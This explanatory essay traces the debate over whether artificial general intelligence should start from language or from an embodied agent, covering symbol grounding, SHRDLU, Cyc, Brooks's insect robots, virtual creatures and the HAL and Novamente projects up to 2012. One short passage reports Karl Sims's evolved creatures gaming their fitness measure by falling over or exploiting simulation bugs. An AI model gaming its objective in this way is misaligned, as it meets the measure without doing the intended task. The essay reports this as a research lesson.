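# Starting with language or with an embodied agent on the way to artificial general intelligence

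## The two starting points and the terms needed to compare them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and do the range of intellectual work people can. Researchers who want to build one have to decide what it learns first. The embodiment-first route starts with an agent that perceives and acts, then adds language. The language-first route starts with language, then adds perception and action.

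A small team with money for one project could build either a simulated animal, such as a dog in a game world that learns to fetch a ball, or a program that learns to converse. Both would be a long way from general intelligence, so the team would need to compare where each kind of learning might lead.

To fetch a ball, a dog has to spot it in the grass, coordinate its legs to reach it, remember where its owner is standing and notice when a plan has failed. Much of thinking may grow out of skills like these. In *Post-Embodied AI* (2004), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argues that steering a body toward goals, some seconds away and others much further off, is good training for controlling anything complicated. He adds that a system practices modelling its own mind by modelling its own body. People also use spatial words such as "through" to talk about things that have no location, which suggests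 that abstract thought draws on experience of space.

The case for starting with conversation rests on how much knowledge people have already put into words. A program that masters language gains access to knowledge of law, cookery and engine repair all at once, and people can teach, question and correct it just by talking. Goertzel favours giving a system a body, but he grants that conversation conveys more than explicit facts, because people often say more than they realise.

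### The terms

AGI contrasts with narrow AI, such as a program that only plays chess. There is no agreed test for AGI. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, define it as matching or surpassing people "across diverse tasks and in a broad range of environments or situations", and they admit that such phrases are subjective. If those tasks include plumbing and nursing, an AGI needs a body by definition, and there is little left to argue about. If they include only intellectual work, the open question is whether a machine needs a body, or at least benefits from one, to learn that work.

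An agent is anything that repeatedly senses its surroundings and acts on them, so that its actions affect what it senses next. Ma and Narayanan (2026) stress in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that an agent in this sense needs no body. For example, a program that opens web pages, edits files and reads the results is an agent.

Embodiment means having a body that can sense and act, through which a system learns from the effects of its actions. Writers disagree about whether a simulated body counts. *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a workshop report by Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), includes physical, biological and simulated systems, provided that the system takes in its environment through sensors, acts on it through actuators (motors, muscles or their simulated equivalents) and keeps one identity through time. Ma and Narayanan define embodiment as presence in the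 physical world, although their introduction also mentions virtual embodiment. These different definitions of a body can make two papers seem to disagree about whether a machine needs one.

Virtual embodiment is embodiment in a simulated world, for example as a character in a game. *Virtual Embodiment* (2016), which proposes using video games in AI research, gives the example of a robot learning what "bumping into a wall" means by bumping into walls, which a virtual agent can also do with virtual walls.

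A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. The model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Given "The dog brought back the", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, and uses large amounts of general data. Fellous and colleagues point out that pretraining is long and expensive and that the weights then stay fixed while people use the model, whereas animals keep learning all their lives.

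Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, with a reward for good outcomes. The simulated dog tries out movements, and when a ball reaches the owner, the training program makes the movements that led there more likely. But a dog that starts by moving its legs at random will hardly ever return a ball, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Researchers call a reward this rare a sparse reward. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, with rewards based on which answers people prefer.

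### Symbol grounding

Symbol grounding is the connection between a word and the thing or experience it stands for. Much of the argument for starting with an embodied agent depends on this connection.

The psychologist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), asked how the symbols in a computer could mean something to the computer itself, and not only to the people reading its output. He compared the problem to learning Chinese as a second language from nothing but a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every string of characters you look up leads only to more characters, which he called a merry-go-round. He thought learning this way would be difficult but perhaps not hopeless, since codebreakers do something similar with ancient scripts. But codebreakers already have a first language and know what sort of thing people tend to write about.

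Harnad then considered a harder case, in which you have to learn Chinese as a *first* language from the same dictionary. He thought this would be impossible, because you would have no other language to compare it with and no experience of the world. In a footnote he added that even the whole of Chinese literature would not help.

On Harnad's account, a learner needs a base of words linked directly to the senses and can build the rest from descriptions. For example, a child who has learned to recognise horses and stripes by seeing them, and is then told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can pick out a zebra at first sight. "Zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats the size of this base as a problem about the structure of dictionaries.

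A learner with only text can know that apples are edible fruits, that they are usually red, green or yellow, and how the word "apple" relates to "orchard" and "cider". Goertzel lists things that someone who handles apples also knows, such as how long and how curved the stems tend to be, how bitter an apple tastes at each stage of ripeness, and how that compares with the bitterness of other fruits. People hardly ever say such things aloud. Small words can be even harder to explain in words. Cyc, a large hand-built database of common-sense facts, had 14 separate definitions of "in", but Goertzel thought they still missed the essential meaning, which people pick up from thousands of examples of one thing being inside another.

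Harnad and Goertzel describe slightly different gaps. Harnad holds that a system with only symbols lacks something that more symbols cannot supply. On his view, a learner could recite everything written about apples and still not know what an apple is. Goertzel thinks the missing facts about apples could in principle all be put into words, and that the difficulty is the labour of writing them down. If Goertzel is right, a learner with enough text could close much of the gap, because growers and cooks have already written down some of those facts.

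*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad aimed the dictionary case at symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and that he thought the grounding problem solvable. Showing whether the case also applies to neural networks that learn from text takes a further argument, and Harnad made one about ChatGPT in *Language Writ Large* (2024). His 1990 point that grounding is strictly a problem for people who want to explain minds gets less attention. If a system of symbols did everything an engineer wanted, the engineer would have no reason to demand that the symbols mean anything to the machine. But Harnad suspected that ungrounded systems would fall short in practice, especially in robotics and machine vision, and experiments can test that prediction.

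### Four positions on the body

Arguments about embodiment often run together four different claims.

The most demanding view is that general intelligence needs a physical body. Goertzel names the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus as its most impassioned defender. Dreyfus thought that separating intelligence from the body made about as much sense as separating cognition from memory. The 2026 survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* similarly places embodied intelligence in a loop of perception, cognition and action in the physical world, where the shape of the body and the laws of physics limit what an agent can do. Tan and Jaiswal are harder to classify because their definition of embodiment allows virtual bodies, yet they expect that most discerning researchers will not believe in an AGI until it has run a robot successfully in live, uncontrolled conditions for a long time. They are predicting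 what would convince people, and a system could pass such a test after learning most of what it knew elsewhere.

Others hold that a simulated body is enough. *Virtual Embodiment* argues for this on practical grounds. The learning systems of 2016 needed millions of examples for tasks that people find trivial. If one attempt at fetching takes thirty seconds, a physical robot would have to work continuously for nearly a year to make a million attempts. Simulated agents can practise with one another without a person supervising each step, and researchers can make the world more complicated as the agents improve. However, an agent can learn only as much as its world contains. Goertzel had made the same complaint about the simulations of 2004, though he also thought that robot projects tended to get stuck on engineering problems before they got to the problem of thinking.

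A third group, which includes Ma and Narayanan, accepts that a machine needs contact with a world outside its own symbols but denies that it needs a body. They imagine a language model that operates on the internet, uses files for memory, can write its own tools, and has the task of earning a certain sum of money. It offers code fixes and data processing, learns which jobs pay, and changes its approach. The agent has no limbs, but it learns when its predictions about what will sell are wrong.

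The final claim is that text is enough to *start*. Someone who holds it may fully expect the system to need cameras, robot arms and a great deal of practice later. This claim is easy to confuse with the much stronger one that text alone is enough to reach general intelligence, which Tan and Jaiswal set out to refute. The language-first route depends only on text being enough to start.

Evidence against one of these claims often doesn't count against the others. If a simulated dog developed general intelligence, that would show that a physical body isn't necessary, but not whether text is enough to start with. If a language model stopped improving, the cause might be that it had no body, or only that it couldn't check its words against anything.

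"Grounding" also needs careful definition. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes grounding through the senses and movement, through reliable channels of information from the world, and through taking part in a community where speakers are held accountable for what they say. For example, a thermometer feed would give a program some information from the world without giving it any ability to move.

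### Necessity and speed

Whether general intelligence requires a body is a separate question from whether to start with one. A body could be unnecessary for general intelligence and still be the quickest way to achieve it, or necessary in the end but a poor place to begin. Goertzel considers embodiment "valuable but not necessary", yet he calls it foolish to attempt an AGI without a body, because teaching one through conversation alone would be painfully slow. Ma and Narayanan, who argue that a body is not necessary, concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first from embodiment.

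It is hard to establish whether general intelligence requires a body because, as the lawyer Subhomoy Bakshi (2026) observes in *What General Intelligence Requires*, human intelligence is the only general intelligence available for study. Every person has a body, but a feature that all people share, such as a liver, may not be necessary for general intelligence. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) accordingly accepts that nobody can understand human intelligence without considering the body, but does not include any particular body in the definition of intelligence in general.

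Needing a body to learn is also different from needing one to think, and the need for learning is what matters when choosing a starting point. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022) describes a workshop where this difference came up. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa pointed to patients who are temporarily paralysed by certain drugs but stay conscious, with their thinking largely intact. Another participant added the case of people with locked-in syndrome, who are almost completely paralysed, and some of whom have written whole books by blinking. This participant argued, and Aizawa agreed, that these people clearly developed their abilities through past interaction with the world, but that this interaction does not explain the abilities they have now.

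Most researchers seem to choose the starting point they expect to be faster. Participants at the same workshop agreed more often about what might be useful in practice than about what was necessary in principle. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) provides older and more limited support, from a survey of 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI. A few were very optimistic about robotics as the path to AGI in the fairly near term, and the rest thought it probably wasn't necessary. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* warns that people who attend such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about when human-level AI will arrive, so the result is weak evidence about the wider field.

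### What to compare

If most teams choose on practical grounds, then the comparison has to be practical too, and five measures cover most of it.

Speed of progress is how much more a system can do after another year of work. It is hard to compare between the two routes because there is no common scale for skills as different as fetching a ball and holding a conversation.

The cost of experience is what it takes to give a system one more thing to learn from. Rereading existing text takes few resources. A simulation has to be built first, and each step then takes computing time. A physical robot learns in real time and can break.

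Commercial pull is the influence of paying customers and investors on what researchers build. Their money funds further training, so one route can move ahead partly because its early products sell. Its lead is therefore weaker evidence about which kind of learning is better.

A system that reads about apples and one that handles them differ in what they learn. Goertzel thought that sorting apples from other objects was too easy a test, and wanted to know whether a system could draw useful conclusions about apples as fluidly as a person does. The same test also applies to an embodied agent, such as a simulated dog that fetches perfectly but cannot follow a sentence.

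Safety covers how well people can foresee, inspect and correct what a system does, and how much harm it can do while they are still learning how it behaves. *Virtual Embodiment* cites as an advantage of simulated worlds that an agent's mistakes there do no immediate damage outside the simulation. A program that converses with real people can affect them immediately.

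## 1950 to 1999, from conversation and blocks worlds to insect robots and virtual creatures

### Turing's two proposals

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in typed conversation. At the end of the paper, he asked how to build such a machine. He guessed that its program would need no more than about a billion binary digits. Sixty people working at his own pace of about a thousand digits a day would take fifty years to write it, so he wanted a faster method. He suggested writing a much simpler program, something like the mind of a child, and then teaching it.

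Turing didn't think the pupil needed much of a body. It would have no legs and might have no eyes. He cited Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, as evidence that teaching works as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. But Keller could still touch, taste, smell and move about. Her teacher taught her the word "water" by spelling it into one hand while water ran over the other. Her education shows that a pupil can learn without sight and hearing, but it doesn't show that a pupil can learn without a body.

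Turing thought the pupil needed a language. He had tried training a simple machine with rewards and punishments, and he saw that if the teacher has no other way of communicating, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. A pupil that can follow orders needs far fewer rewards. The same limit explains why a simulated dog learns so little from a sparse reward.

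He then described two places to start. One was a very abstract activity, such as chess, which many people favoured. The other was to give the machine the best sense organs that money could buy and teach it to understand and speak English, by pointing at things and naming them as people do with a child. Turing didn't know which was right and thought researchers should try both. His options don't quite match the two routes that researchers argue about now, because a chess program needs neither language nor a body, and the machine with sense organs would learn to perceive and to talk at the same time.

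### SHRDLU and its simulated table

Most researchers spent the next few decades on abstract activities, which came to include conversation about very small worlds. The most admired program of this kind was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970. A person typed English sentences, and the program typed replies and used a simulated arm to move coloured blocks and pyramids around a table on a display screen.

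In *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, Winograd (1971) argued that a computer can't deal sensibly with language unless it understands the subject. Suppose a city council refuses some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence". Readers take "they" to mean the councillors, but would take it to mean the women if the sentence ended "because they advocated revolution". The grammar is the same in both cases, so readers must be using what they know about councils and demonstrators. Winograd couldn't give a program everything people know, so he gave it detailed knowledge of a table of toys.

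The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (1976), in *Natural Language Understanding Systems Within the A.I. Paradigm*, traces how the program handles the typed command "pick up a big red block" when a green block is sitting on the red one.

SHRDLU starts with the grammar, whose rules are small programs. The program for clauses checks the first word. "Pick" is a verb, so the clause may be a command, and the program for verb groups labels "pick" as the main verb. Another program recognises "a big red block" as a phrase describing an object.

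SHRDLU then looks for the object by turning the phrase into a search for some X such that X is a block, X is red and X is big. It searches a database of facts about the table, such as "B1 is a block" and "B1 is red". The word "a" means that any match will do. "Grasp the pyramid" would have failed, because "the" implies that the speaker has one pyramid in mind and there are three on the table. SHRDLU replies that it doesn't understand which pyramid the person means.

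SHRDLU then plans the action. It defines picking something up as grasping it and then raising the hand, and each of those is a goal with its own procedure. The green block is in the way, so the program adds the goal of clearing the red block, which requires finding an empty space for the green block and moving it there. The hand then grasps the red block and lifts it.

Finally, SHRDLU types "OK". It also keeps a record of its goals. If the person asks why it moved the green block, it looks one level up in the record and answers that it was clearing off the red one. If the person keeps asking why, it eventually answers that the person asked it to.

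These stages could correct one another. Given "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", SHRDLU first grouped "the blue pyramid on the block" as one phrase. It checked the table, found no such pyramid, and tried another reading, in which the block was in the box. A person could also teach SHRDLU a word by defining it. After learning that a "steeple" is a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, it could build one, much as Harnad's child can pick out a zebra from a description.

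In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a gloomy report on AI for Britain's Science Research Council, and SHRDLU was one of the few hopeful signs he saw. Wilks reports that by the following year Winograd had stopped work on SHRDLU and begun a new system based on entirely different principles.

Wilks explains why critics thought SHRDLU could not be extended. Most ordinary words have several meanings, but he found only one clear example in the whole system, "contain". SHRDLU's definition of "pick up" is a procedure for moving a simulated hand, which doesn't help interpret a sentence about picking up your bags and running for a train. The table was also a closed world, where the program could deduce everything it needed. Wilks contrasts this with a sentence in which soldiers fire at some women and the speaker sees several fall. Readers can tell that the women fell only because they know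 that people who are shot *tend* to fall, and SHRDLU could not reason from tendencies.

Wilks also gave the defence that nobody had shown these things couldn't be added. That was fair, but a person would have to write each addition. Winograd later said he had worked through the published dialogue line by line, and that the program had a good chance of answering a new question only if it was close to one already in the dialogue.

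SHRDLU is hard to classify as embodied or disembodied. It had a simulated arm, and its words referred to things the arm could move. But the colours, shapes and positions of the blocks were in its database from the start, so it never had to find a block in an image, and its arm never slipped. It also didn't learn from the effects of its actions, and such learning is the part of embodiment that matters most to people who want to start with an embodied agent.

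### Cyc and common sense written by hand

For a program like SHRDLU to discuss any subject, somebody would have to write down all the knowledge it would need. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to do this in 1984, when he started Cyc at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Texas. His plan covered about ten years.

Lenat's team wanted to record the knowledge that an encyclopedia leaves out because its writers assume readers already have it. In one of Lenat's examples, a reader learns that Napoleon died and then that Wellington was saddened. The reader infers at once that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard the news. To do the same, a program needs to have, in some form, the facts that people stay dead, that the dead don't feel sad, and that people react only to events they know about. The team wrote such facts in a formal language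 based on logic, and an inference program combined them to answer questions. They divided the facts into contexts, so that one context could contain the statement that Dracula is a vampire and another the statement that there are no vampires.

Lenat expected entering knowledge by hand to be only the first stage. Once Cyc had enough common sense, he expected it to learn by reading ordinary text, while people answered its questions. He hoped to reach that point by the mid-1990s.

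In *CYC* (1995), Lenat reported that the project had taken about a hundred person-years. Cyc had around 100,000 general concepts and a million hand-written statements about them, or about forty statements per person per working day. It could find some things that keyword search couldn't. Someone looking for a picture of a happy person could find one whose caption described a man watching his daughter learn to walk, because Cyc could connect parents, children and pride. But when the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt visited in 1994 with a list of everyday questions, he found that Cyc was far from able to answer most of them. By 1999 people were still entering most of the knowledge. The project had shown that a team could write a million pieces of common sense, but not that a million was anywhere near enough, or that the system would eventually start to learn by itself. Goertzel, writing in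 the next decade, thought the problem was the method rather than the amount of knowledge.

### Brooks's case for starting with insects

Rodney Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at MIT, thought AI researchers had started with the wrong abilities. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) bases this argument on how long each ability took to evolve. By his dates, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish 550 million years ago and insects 450 million years ago. The immediate predecessors of the great apes came 18 million years ago, people in roughly their present form 2.5 million, farming 19,000 and writing less than 5,000. (Researchers now date modern humans to around 300,000 years ago, which strengthens the pattern.) Most of that time went into the evolution of moving around, sensing and staying alive in a changing world, so Brooks concluded that these must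 be the hard part, and that language and reasoning must be "rather simple" once an animal has the rest.

Brooks considered an opposite reading of the same dates. Progress sped up once symbols had evolved, so perhaps symbols were the key invention and researchers can start with them. He replied that mobile robots relying on symbols had performed worse than robots built his way. The Stanford Cart, an older robot built by the roboticist Hans Moravec, shows the sort of trouble he had in mind. In 1979 it took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs, because it stopped after every metre or so to update an internal model of its surroundings and plan the next move.

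This evidence supports Brooks's claims about crossing rooms, but it doesn't show that language is easy to add once a robot can do that. The time an ability took to evolve is a poor guide to how hard it is to build. Language was not a goal of evolution, and much of those three billion years went into the chemistry of cells, which engineers can skip. Eyes evolved many times and human language apparently only once, which might suggest that language is the harder step.

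Brooks's alternative was the subsumption architecture, which controls a robot through several layers, each connecting sensors to motors. Engineers get the lowest layer working first, then add the next without changing the one below. No central program holds a model of the world, because Brooks held that "the world is its own best model". He argued that the world is always complete and up to date, though the robot has to sense it well enough.

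His first robot, Allen, had three layers. The lowest layer kept Allen from hitting things. It treated each sonar echo as a push away from the obstacle that weakened with the square of the distance, and added the pushes to get a direction. Allen would sit in the middle of a room until somebody approached and then scurry away. The middle layer picked a random direction about every ten seconds, and the top layer looked for distant places and headed for them. A higher layer took control by blocking the messages from the layer below for a fraction of a second and putting its own in their place. If it stopped sending messages, the simpler behaviour took over again. The direction sent by the higher layer still took account of nearby obstacles.

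Later robots did more with the same design:

- Herbert wandered around offices and stole empty soda cans from people's desks. The part of the program that found cans never told the arm about them. The arm started to move when it sensed that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. As a result, Herbert would also accept a can that somebody handed to it, although nobody had programmed that.
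- Genghis had six legs, weighed a kilogram and walked over rough ground with 12 motors and 12 force sensors. It had no central record of where its legs were.
- Toto built maps, which critics might have thought impossible without a central model. Each landmark it found became a small active process linked to its neighbours, and a destination spread a signal through these links to guide the robot there.

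These robots worked in real offices, which SHRDLU could not have talked about or moved through. In 1991 Brooks drew the stronger conclusion that a system built up this way doesn't need to rely on representations at all. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) placed the work closer to biology than to what people usually called AI.

But people had written every layer by hand, just as they had written Cyc. In 1990 Brooks himself listed the open problems, which included getting more than about a dozen behaviours to cooperate and automating the building of new ones. Herbert's arm alone already used 15. The robots also had bodies but didn't learn their skills from experience, so they tested only half of the idea of embodiment used here.

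### Moravec's paradox and the missing path to language

Moravec had come to a similar view in *Mind Children* (1988), where he observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. His explanation was also evolutionary. Seeing and moving feel effortless because the brain has refined them over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought feels hard because it is recent and we don't do it very well. Turing had guessed in 1950 that most of the brain's storage holds visual impressions and only a very small fraction serves the higher kinds of thinking.

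The paradox can be used to argue for either starting point. Brooks took the difficulty of perception as a reason to work on it first, since everything else depends on it. Someone with a limited budget could equally take it as a reason to postpone perception and work on abilities that are easier to build. Which is right depends on whether those easier abilities, when built alone, turn out to be the same ones people have.

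The cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991) raised the opposite worry in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* He agreed that a surprising amount of behaviour needs no reasoning, but argued that an animal without concepts is limited in what it can do. A creature with a concept of a can is able to recognise one from any side, wonder where it went and plan to fetch it tomorrow. Herbert could do none of these, because it only reacted to what its sensors picked up. Kirsh saw no reason to expect that adding more reactions would produce concepts, let alone a language to express them.

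"Elephants Don't Play Chess", Brooks's 1990 paper, answered part of this. It argued that an elephant's intelligence is worth studying even though it can't play chess, just as nobody faults a medical program for being unable to climb mountains. Brooks asked the field to be as patient with his approach as it had been with symbolic AI. He also admitted that both approaches relied on hope. Symbol researchers hoped that sophisticated reasoning in very simple worlds would carry over to messy ones, and he hoped that simple behaviour in messy worlds would become sophisticated.

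In 1993 Rodney Brooks moved on from insect robots to Cog, a humanoid robot with a head, arms and torso, without first building anything like a reptile or a dog. By the end of the decade Cog could follow moving things with its eyes and reach towards them, but it couldn't hold a conversation.

### Virtual creatures

Two projects of the 1990s took on the problem of who writes the behaviours, and both used simulated bodies.

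In *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), the computer artist and researcher Karl Sims used simulated evolution to design animals made of blocks, which moved in a simulated world with gravity, friction and collisions. A creature's genes formed a graph, in which each node described one block's size, the kind of joint that attached it, and a small set of simulated neurons that controlled it. A node could connect back to itself, so one gene for a segment could produce a chain of segments, like the body of a centipede. The neurons received signals about joint angles, contact and light. They could add, compare or store values, or oscillate, and their outputs set the forces at the joints.

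Sims started with random creatures, typically 300 at a time, and scored each one on a task such as swimming as far as possible. About the best fifth survived, and their mutated and recombined offspring replaced the rest. A run of 100 generations took around three hours on a supercomputer with 32 processors. The results included swimmers that looked like snakes or tadpoles, walkers that hopped or shuffled, and creatures that followed a light. In a second paper that year, pairs of creatures competed for possession of a cube.

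Some creatures also evolved to score well in ways Sims didn't want. Tall ones could gain speed just by falling over, so he had to let each creature settle on the ground before the test began. He also warned that creatures would evolve to exploit any bug in the simulated physics. They were good at exactly what he measured, which was a few seconds of movement, and none learned anything during its own life.

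Individuals did learn in Creatures, a 1996 game designed by the British programmer Steve Grand. Players hatched, raised, taught and bred furry animals called norns on home computers. In their paper *Creatures*, Grand, Cliff and Malhotra (1997) described a norn's brain as having about 1,000 neurons in nine groups, with around 5,000 connections. Some neurons responded to the object the norn was attending to, others responded to the norn's needs, and one group determined its action, such as pushing, picking up or eating.

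Each norn had a simulated chemistry as well as a brain. Hunger, pain and boredom were chemicals whose levels rose and fell. When a hungry norn ate food, the level of its hunger chemical dropped, and the reaction that lowered it released a reward chemical. The reward strengthened the connections that had just been active, so the norn was more likely to eat the next time it was hungry and near food. Pain released a punishment chemical that had the opposite effect. The player could also tickle a norn to reward it or slap it to punish it. This was reinforcement learning with several needs providing frequent rewards, which avoided much of the problem of sparse rewards.

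Norns could also learn words. A player pointed at an object and typed its name, and a norn that was paying attention learned to connect the two. It could also learn verbs and respond to short commands made of an action and an object, such as "push ball". This way of teaching is very close to Turing's suggestion of pointing at things and naming them, and each word was connected to things the norn could act on and that affected how it felt. But norns couldn't understand anything more complex than a verb and an object. A norn couldn't have followed the question SHRDLU was asked about whether it had touched any pyramid before putting the green one on the little cube.

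Creatures sold hundreds of thousands of copies, and players traded norns over the internet. The game may well have put more learning agents into the world than all the laboratories of the time. It also avoided perception, which Moravec and Brooks thought was the hardest problem. A norn didn't have to find a ball in an image, because its brain received the kind of object nearby directly from the game. Brooks had warned in 1992 that programs developed on simulated robots could fail completely on real ones, where sensors are noisy and wheels slip.

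### Where this left the two routes in 1999

Chess, the abstract starting point Turing had suggested, led to the decade's most famous success in 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second, but its success did not make it any easier to build machines that could converse or perceive.

On language, SHRDLU was still a strong demonstration of what a program could do with a sentence when it had detailed knowledge of the subject. Cyc had shown that supplying such knowledge for any larger subject takes a great deal of work. Alberts (2020), in *Not cheating on the Turing Test*, describes how researchers turned in the 1990s from hand-written rules to statistics drawn from many examples of human behavior. They built useful systems for narrow jobs and mostly set aside the goal of general intelligence.

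Brooks's robots were the better evidence that useful behaviour can come from a body and simple reactions, without a model of the world. Sims had shown that a search could design the body and its reactions together, and Grand had shown that one small simulated brain could learn from its needs and attach words to things. But no robot or virtual creature had progressed from these abilities to full sentences. Brooks's claim that reasoning would be simple once the rest was in place was still untested, because nobody had built the rest.

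## 2000 to 2012, virtual dogs, planned virtual infants and machines taught by talk alone

Two small companies took up Turing's idea of writing a program with the mind of a child and then teaching it. Artificial Intelligence NV, an Israeli company known as Ai, built a program called HAL and taught it only by typing to it. Novamente, Ben Goertzel's company in Washington, DC, gave its program the body of a simulated dog. Both companies hoped their programs would reach something like adult human ability within about ten years.

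### HAL, a child taught by typing

The entrepreneur Jack Dunietz founded Ai in 2000 in a converted mansion near Tel Aviv. Its researchers included the programmer Jason Hutchens, who had already written a popular chat program called MegaHAL. He describes both programs in a chapter of *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2009).

MegaHAL counted which words followed which in everything visitors to its web page typed. If visitors had often typed "be" after "going to", MegaHAL was likely to continue "going to" with "be". Hutchens also made every reply include a keyword from the visitor's message so it would seem relevant. He estimated that about one reply in ten was uncannily good, which was enough to keep some people typing for hours. MegaHAL came second in the 1998 Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on Turing's test. But most of its replies made little sense, and it had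 no way of learning that one reply was better than another.

HAL could learn this from its trainer. Treister-Goren and Hutchens explain in *Creating AI* (2001) that HAL combined two statistical models. One predicted the next symbol in the conversation, and the other predicted which of HAL's own outputs would earn a reward. HAL balanced the two when choosing what to type, so it favored text that was both likely as language and likely to be rewarded.

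HAL started with single characters, without being told what a word was or that spaces separate words. When treating two neighbouring symbols as one improved its predictions, it joined them into a new symbol, which it could then join to others until it had whole words. It learned about six words from one page of dialogue. HAL also grouped symbols that appeared in similar places. If "juice" and "milk" did so, for example, it could apply what it had learned about the more common word to the rarer one. It could later split any pair or group that turned out to be a mistake.

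Turing had noticed that a teacher who can only reward and punish passes on very little information. Ai's trainers got around this by editing HAL's replies. When HAL typed something wrong, the trainer deleted everything from the first bad character onwards and typed a better ending. The text she kept counted as a reward, the first deleted character as a punishment, and the new ending as an example to copy.

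HAL called its main trainer, the neurolinguist Anat Treister-Goren, "mommy". Chen (2001) reported for the BBC in *Computer babbles like a baby* that they talked every day, sometimes for hours, about playing with a ball or going to the zoo. Treister-Goren admitted that she had tried to call HAL "it" and given up.

Ai measured progress against the milestones of child language. It gave a transcript to an outside psycholinguist, who concluded that HAL was conversing like a 15-month-old. HAL used ten words of its own, responded sensibly to about 60, and produced utterances that averaged one and a half words. Ai announced that HAL had passed the Turing test at the level of a 15-month-old.

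That standard is easy to meet, because someone who says ten words has few chances to say anything wrong. The psycholinguist also seems to have been a generous judge. When the trainer asked HAL to say "book", it typed "block". She explained that a small child would find the two words hard to tell apart by ear and would choose the closest sound, but HAL received only letters. According to Treister-Goren and Hutchens, she knew that HAL was a program when she gave this explanation.

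A later version of HAL reached what the company called the level of an 18-month-old. In one conversation about going to the park, HAL proposed "take car bye bye" and asked for its ball. When the trainer agreed to pack some bananas, HAL replied that monkeys eat bananas, repeating a phrase from an earlier conversation about the zoo. The reply fit the conversation, but HAL had never been to a zoo or seen a banana. It had learned which words went with "bananas", much like Harnad's learner with a Chinese dictionary. Treister-Goren and Hutchens argued that we guess what children mean from fragments like these, and that a computer deserves the same treatment.

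Hutchens thought the hard part was getting from nothing to the level of a five-year-old, and that adult conversation would then be "more of the same". Dunietz told Chen that by 2010 computers like HAL would talk naturally with people and run their schedules. The technology slump of the early 2000s forced Ai to shrink, although work on HAL continued. In June 2010 Dunietz (spelled Donitz in the English translation) published *What does the computer say?*, which reports that Ai had developed five generations of the program and that tens of thousands of people had talked to them. Some had spent hundreds of hours teaching a private copy.

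By then a trainer corrected the program by typing "wrong" and a better sentence, and the program looked for patterns in the corrections. In one example, a trainer introduced himself as Reuven and taught HAL to greet him by name. When the next person said his name was Shimon, HAL called him Reuven too. After one more correction, it greeted a third person by the right name. HAL had generalised from two examples, but this was a very small achievement for a project in its eleventh year. Ai's other chat program, Alan, still described HAL as the baby of the company.

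### Goertzel's plan for a body, conversation and stored knowledge

Goertzel had cited HAL in his 2004 essay "Post-Embodied AI" as an example of teaching through conversation. He thought the idea would be "very, very painfully slow" but not fundamentally flawed. The rest of the essay is about how to go faster.

He split building an AGI into two stages. First, programmers write a "proto-AGI", which has all the machinery for learning and reasoning but knows almost nothing. Then people teach it. On this view a body is a teaching aid rather than part of what makes something intelligent, so the case for it depends on how well the other teaching aids work.

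One alternative was to write the knowledge down. Cyc had done this in formal logic. Mindpixel collected statements in ordinary English from volunteers on the web, but Goertzel judged the result mostly useless because so many volunteers had typed in jokes. Even careful volunteers would have left out what people know but rarely put into words.

Goertzel still thought written knowledge could speed up conversation, provided it came in the right form. A program told "Ben just gave Izabela the red ball" should work out that Izabela now has the ball. Cyc already contained the rule needed for this, but Novamente's program stored facts from Cyc and facts from English sentences in quite different formats, and connecting them took a lot of reasoning. If someone typed the rule in English instead ("After X gives Y to Z, then shortly after that, Z has Y"), the program translated it in the same way as the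 sentence about Ben, and the two matched almost at once. Goertzel therefore wanted something like Cyc written in simple English.

Goertzel thought a program could not get common sense just by reading the huge amount of English already on the web. To get common sense out of ordinary text, the program would have to understand sophisticated language, but work in computational linguistics suggested that understanding sophisticated language takes common sense. He called this a chicken-and-egg problem. His solution was to start the program on a database of very simple sentences, with a person correcting its mistakes, and let it work up to harder text.

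Experience gained through a body would then supply what the sentences left out. After Ben gives Izabela a ball, he no longer has it, but after he gives her a cold, he may still have it himself. A programmer could add a rule that solid objects change hands and colds don't, but would then have to add endless exceptions to that rule. A program that had watched and taken part in a lot of giving could learn the exceptions itself. It would also learn more easily than a program that had only experience, because it would be adjusting a rule it had been told.

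Goertzel also argued that a body would help the people teaching the machine, because people have some feel for how a creature with a body learns. A mind that grew up without one would be more alien and harder for its makers to monitor and correct. He admitted that a mind raised in a robot's body would still be alien, though less so. If he could choose, he would give the robot sensitive skin all over, like "a digital Helen Keller", before he gave it a camera.

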